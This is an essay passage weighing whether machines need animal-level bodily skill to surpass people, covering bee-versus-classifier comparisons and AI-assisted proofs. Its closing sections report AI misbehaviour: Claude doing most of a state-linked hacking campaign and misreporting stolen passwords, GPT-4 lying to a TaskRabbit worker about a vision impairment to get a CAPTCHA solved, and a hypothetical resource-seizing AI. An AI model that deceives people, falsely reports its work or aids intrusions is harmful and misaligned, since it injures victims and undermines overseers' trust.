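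All these figures leave out the computation used in training. Training Lee and colleagues' network took very roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a whole bee's brain would perform in one or two weeks by Shor's estimate. That is far more than it takes to sort one picture, but evolution and the insect's earlier life also trained the bee's brain, and nobody knows how to count the computation in either.

### Shah's objection

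Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the comparison but thought it favoured the machine. A program trained for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to judge distance and notice movement, while the program needs only the features that help it sort pictures. Shah suspected the program would fail on very different images, such as stylised drawings, where a bee might cope. He also suggested that a bee might know the right answer 90% of the time but go to it only 60% of the time.

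Shah was mainly interested in what the comparison implied for Cotra's forecast. Taken at face value, the factor of 1,000 suggests that a world-transforming AI would need a thousandth of the computing power of a human brain. Shah expected such an AI to need broader abilities than an image classifier has, so he divided the factor by about 50, to 20, and called this a rough guess. The same discount would leave the small network about 14 times as efficient as the bee but make the ResNet-12 less than half as efficient as the bee. The uncertainties are too large to say with confidence which of the three uses computing better.

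The objection is right about efficiency, because the calculation leaves out most of what a bee's brain can do. It is weaker against the scores, because a program can sort pictures better than a bee even if it can't navigate. A large general-purpose model that recognises pictures would not be open to the charge of narrowness, but it would use far more computing per picture than Shor's figure for the bee.

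Shor calculated that the factor of 1,000 would bring the middle estimate of Cotra's forecast forward from about 2050 to 2035, but advised moving it only to 2045. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that the original forecast was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast AI methods would improve. She had expected better methods to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. A ratio between a bee and a program from 2019 can therefore go out of date quickly as programs improve.

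### Learning from few examples

The stronger argument for the bees' superiority is that they need so little practice. They learned the maze in about 80 rewarded visits, using only four pictures, and then generalised by matching categories. The program was trained on 48,000 pictures, in small tasks just like the test. Shor therefore considered the bees' ability to learn more impressive than the program's.

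The two kinds of practice are hard to compare, however. A bee enters the maze with a brain that evolved to find flowers and with experience from earlier flights. The program starts with random numbers and has to learn even what an edge looks like. After that, it can learn a new category from one look at one picture, while the bees saw the same four pictures repeatedly. Shor suspected that the bees needed the repetition to understand the task rather than to learn the pictures, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

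How much the bees understood is also unclear. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes them as able to recognise a shared layout in otherwise very different images. Every landscape in the maze had blue sky above darker bush, so a bee could have recognised one by its horizon. Zhang's group thought that bees might be comparing a few such features, without a human-like idea of a landscape. Bees' apparent ability to learn the concepts "above" and "below" may also have a simple explanation. In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) filmed bees inspecting the parts of each pattern one after another, which let them solve the problem without the concept.

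Machines can now also add new categories using little energy. Wibowo and colleagues wrote a program for a small, low-power chip that learns a category from five pictures in about a quarter of a second, using as little as 0.012 joules. It averages the features of the five pictures and stores the result, so it does not overwrite the categories it learned earlier. After ordinary training on 60 categories, it learned 40 more, five at a time. Versions small enough for such chips averaged up to 66.5% correct across old and new categories together. Choosing among as many as 100 categories is much harder than choosing among four, though the program still depended on its earlier training. Its low energy use makes it less plausible that few-shot learning requires an animal's brain.

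### How bees scan a pattern

Bees move while they look, but Shor's calculation treats their view as one still picture. *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* reports that bumblebees scan selected parts of a pattern as they fly, which helps them tell patterns apart. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a computer model at the University of Sheffield to find out why scanning helps.

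The model takes five overlapping views as it sweeps across a pattern. It passes them through layers of simulated neurons to just 50 cells, which represent part of the bee's visual system. Before any training with rewards, the researchers showed the model pictures of flowers and natural scenes. Its connections adjusted themselves until each of the 50 cells responded to edges at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. A simulated mushroom body then learned which patterns earned a reward.

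The researchers asked the model to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a choice that guessing would get right half the time. How it scanned the pattern made a large difference:

- sweeping across the lower left corner: at least 98% correct
- sweeping across the lower half: at least 96%
- sweeping across the lower half too fast: 70%
- sweeping across the whole pattern: 60% to 63%
- staying still: 60%

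The model failed from more than 10 centimetres away. In Zhang's maze, the bees probably chose from the second chamber, which was too far away for them to inspect the pictures closely. This fits Shor's view that poor eyesight kept their scores down.

With 36 cells, though not with 16, the model could also recognise a human face it had learned. If real bees manage with so few, Shor's assumption that a third of the brain works on the task is much too high, and the bee is more efficient than the factor of 1,000 implies. But the model shows only that so few cells can be enough, and a real bee may use many more neurons. The model also failed to tell apart patterns that differed in how lines were arranged across four quarters, which real bees can do. MaBouDi and colleagues think the model would need longer, more flexible scans and some working memory to do this.

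The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI and robotics* suggests that future robots could gather information by moving instead of relying on massive computing power. This is a reasonable hope, but the study did not include a robot or compare the computing power needed by its model with that needed by an ordinary classifier. If the idea works, engineers will have copied one of the bee's advantages, which would be evidence against the view that the bee's abilities are out of reach for machines.

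### A ceiling at the bee's level

Image classifiers show no sign of a ceiling at the bee's level when sorting still pictures. A program from 2019 scored 72.8% where bees would have scored about 55%, and better programs already existed. But the comparison is weak because the bees and the programs saw different pictures. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier on Zhang's own flowers, stems and landscapes at 20 by 20 pixels, which would be easy to do and much fairer.

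The scores matter more here than the factor of 1,000, which concerns efficiency rather than ability. Even if bees were 1,000 times as efficient as the program, engineers could use a computer 1,000 times as powerful, unless the machine had to carry it in flight. Shor estimates the whole bee brain's computation at about 13 billion FLOP per second, which an ordinary laptop can already match. Even with Carlsmith's highest compute figures, the total is about a trillion, which a good graphics card can exceed. This supports Daniel Lemire's suspicion that weak hardware is not holding computers back.

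Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of this, since a fixed set of photographs is not an open environment. The comparison is evidence against the view that a bee's eyes and brain together set the limit of visual recognition, but it does not show how hard it is to build a machine that recognises a flower while flying towards it in the wind.

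## Whether a machine without animal-level bodily skill can surpass people

A computer that sorts photographs better than a bee still cannot fly to a flower. For Landgrebe and Smith, a machine that fails to match an insect cannot have any higher kind of intelligence. This assumes that abilities come in a fixed order, so that a machine must have an insect's abilities before it can have higher ones. Their conclusion about superintelligence depends on this assumption, but they offer no separate argument for it.

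### Is there a ladder?

The ladder holds by definition if only an agent in Landgrebe and Smith's sense can count as intelligent, but that definition does not protect people from machines. To show that people have nothing to fear, they need the factual claim that a machine that cannot do what an insect does will also be unable to reason, plan and invent as well as people.

Some abilities do depend on others in this way. Nobody can do long multiplication without being able to add. Animals also evolved movement before thought, but engineers need not follow that order.

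Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He compares it to the old picture of evolution as a climb from fish to reptile to mammal to human. Every living species descends from three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks animals can't be ranked by intelligence either, because a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus are each good at different things.

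The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reach a similar view more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as success at achieving goals in different environments, but they see no neutral way to weight the many possible goals and environments. A bee ranks above a language model if navigation counts for a lot, and below it if proofs do. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike ours.

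They also point out that the ladder would not follow even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale. A machine rising past the human level would have to equal people overall at some point, but it could still be much better than them at some tasks and much worse at others.

Kelly also uses his view to argue against superintelligence. If intelligence has no single scale, he argues, "smarter than humans" means nothing. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

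A machine can be far more capable than people where it matters without being better at everything. Remaining better at folding sheets would do little to help a society facing an opponent better at science, strategy and persuasion. Kelly's trade-off also applies mainly to a mind of fixed size, whereas a large data centre can run a different specialist for each job. He concedes that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more cautious than Kelly. They expect only that people will keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains.

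### Results from systems without bodies

The ladder fails as a factual claim if one machine does something far above the insect's level while failing at the insect's. Mathematics offers the clearest cases, and the most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers. Riemann's hypothesis was that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This controls how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number cannot be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

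On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program found no errors in almost 1.5 million statements and definitions. Within a week a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, had shortened the proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000.

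Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge had two ideas from a simpler problem and steered Claude to a setting where they might combine. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see this as "centaur science", in which a person and a machine discover what neither could have found alone.

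Claude had worked more independently in August 2026, when Anthropic asked it to attempt the same hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved on what mathematicians could prove about the share of zeros that lie where Riemann expected. Anthropic describes this improvement as an unintended by-product. Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

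A month earlier, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A calculus test gives a number at each point, and the rule can be undone near that point if the number is not zero. The conjecture said that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another rule of the same kind can undo the whole rule. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge posted the result on social media, thanking a friend who had suggested the problem, and that several mathematicians verified it.

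None of this required a body, and Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the same family, completed none of the tasks in Robots' Last Exam when it had to control a simulated robot body. Machines of this kind can therefore handle a cup worse than a small child does and still help solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. This refutes the ladder as a factual claim, even though Alpöge contributed to the proof, because he contributed mathematics and not bodily skill.

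Success in mathematics doesn't show that machines surpass people across most kinds of thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from one success, or stupidity from one absurd mistake. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a program such as Lean can immediately check whether a proof is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

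### The forecast about conversation

Conversation is a much less tidy skill than mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2021 that, after more than fifty years of work, chatbots still could not smoothly book a flight. They described a program that responds spontaneously over a longer period, as people do, as an "unreachable" goal. They predicted that a trained model would fail in the next conversation or one soon afterwards, and would fail differently from people.

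ChatGPT appeared the following year. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. Participants picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular personality. Five minutes is short, and language models still make mistakes few people would make, such as inventing a book and its author. Landgrebe and Smith were right about such odd failures but wrong that machines could not converse freely.

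They did not accept this in their 2024 reply to critics. They wrote that language models understand nothing, because the models only compute the most likely sequence of symbols, and that ChatGPT is still narrow AI, because it can respond only to prompts about what its training material covers. They also gave a new version of their argument about data, which is that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so nobody can collect enough of them to train a model.

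A learner has to find what the examples have in common, and does not need to have seen them all. If every remark allows 1,000 sensible replies, a series of four replies can indeed go in more ways (a trillion) than the galaxy has stars (a few hundred billion). But chess has vastly more possible games than that, and programs that have seen only a tiny fraction of them beat every human player.

The word "narrow" has also become hard to defend, since no training material contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith could still use the definition they take from the philosopher Max Scheler, which says that an intelligent creature handles a new situation suddenly and without trial and error. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August would not meet that definition, but neither would most human mathematics.

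### Borrowing from people with bodies

A stronger reply in defense of a ceiling is that these systems get their knowledge from people. People learned about number, shape and motion by handling things and moving around, and then wrote down what they learned. A language model is trained on those writings, so it may still depend on people's bodies.

There is plenty of evidence that these results borrow from earlier work. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code for the Riemann proof depends directly on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that people began building years before. Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide to the proof lists the published results it uses. In related work on the equations of fluid flow, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used several language models to complete a programme whose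 key ideas came from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Mathematicians do not yet know how much of the Riemann proof is new. OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this earlier proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but had not put together. At first glance, he thought the full proof had completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say whether the full proof was a deep conceptual advance or used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not yet know what it was.

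Still, borrowing explains how these systems started and does not limit how far they can go. Human mathematicians also learn almost everything they know from other people, and students regularly surpass the people who wrote their textbooks. Borrowing would impose a ceiling only if machines could do no more than rearrange what people with bodies had already thought. Even rearrangement may be enough to surpass people, who had many of the same ideas for decades without combining them.

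Researchers could test whether machines do more than rearrange known ideas, for example by tracing every definition and step of the Riemann proof through the published literature. If all of them already appear there, Claude recombined known ideas. If the proof contains a new concept that other mathematicians then find useful, Claude did something closer to what mathematicians call theory building. The invention of negative numbers was an advance of this kind, because it let people subtract three from two.

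A better test would control what the machine could have borrowed from people. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1900, give it the experimental results known at the time, and see whether it arrived at relativity. Success would be strong evidence of independent ability, but failure would be harder to interpret because much less text survives from before 1900. An easier test would give today's models problems that range from very similar to very different from published ones. If a model is only borrowing, its success rate should fall steeply as the problems become less familiar. Running the same problems with and without an expert like Alpöge would also help measure how much the expert contributes.

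AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky's example of a program that taught itself Go, has already passed a test of this sort. But in Go the rules alone provide perfect feedback, and the same is largely true of formal mathematics. The borrowing argument is therefore more plausible for subjects where feedback comes only from the physical world.

### Knowledge that needs experiments

Kelly makes that case against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists 1,000 times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would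 run more slowly than the body does.

Suppose each round of a medical project takes four weeks to grow cells and four weeks to think about the results. A machine that did the thinking instantly would only halve the project's length, unless it also chose better experiments or ran more of them at once. It probably could do both, and Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly. Still, his argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine could cure cancer in an afternoon.

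Kelly concludes that a useful AI must be "embodied in the world", but his examples do not require a body like an animal's. Colliders and telescopes work without limbs or the ability to navigate. A machine could control such instruments remotely, or ask a technician to run an experiment and report the result. The mathematical results are little evidence of how well that would work, because mathematicians seldom need a laboratory.

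### Danger without a robot body

Even if no robot ever senses and moves as well as a bee, Landgrebe and Smith's "no reason to fear" would not follow, because a machine that never moves can still cause people serious harm. In their 2024 reply, they also argued that seeking power takes a will, which computers can never have. But a program can pursue a harmful goal because somebody gave it that goal, or because it takes a harmless one too far. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing equipment. Such an AI needs no will beyond the instruction it received.

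Computer networks are the most direct way for a machine to cause harm without a robot body. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. The case shows how such harm can occur, but not how large it can become, because people chose the targets and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

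A machine can also get people to act for it. When researchers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it needed to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. With a researcher operating the browser, it hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This was a small, supervised test, but it shows how a program with money and a plausible story can get a person to do a visual task for it.

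AI research itself may be a third route, since much of it consists of writing and testing programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose reaction to the Riemann proof thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, well short of weapons grade. Understanding AI is unsure whether the methods extend that far. But one week before the proof was announced, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035, which is a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's sense of what is far off.

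A bodily ceiling would protect against some other dangers. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that today's machines lack the drives of living things, and he considers an intelligence explosion biologically implausible. He still worries, because bacteria have almost no intelligence and kill more people than smart bombs do. A simple machine that gathered its own energy and built copies of itself could spread like smallpox or the zebra mussel, so he proposes engineering standards that forbid machines to harvest energy directly from their surroundings. Such a machine would have to meet something close to Brooks's standard, including the part about reproduction. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about insects, the physical threat Hossaini describes cannot happen, although software could still copy itself from one computer to another.

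### What would still need hands

Every computer depends on the physical work of people who mine metals, run chip factories, repair power lines and replace failed parts in data centres. A machine that killed or disabled these people would soon stop working unless robots could take over their jobs. If machines could never match animals' bodily skill, they might always need these people, and this is the best argument that such a ceiling would make people safer.

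But this protection has gaps. Workers can withhold their labour only if they know what they are working for and can agree to stop, and a machine that pays them through an ordinary company may give them no reason to stop. A machine that depends on people can also do great damage if its instructions don't include preserving itself, or if the people who gave them disregard its survival.

Replacing those workers might not take animal-level skill either. Robots that could not cross uneven ground have welded car bodies for decades because engineers arranged the factory around them. A machine good at planning could rearrange mines, power stations and chip plants in the same way, and would then need people only for the jobs nobody had managed to simplify.
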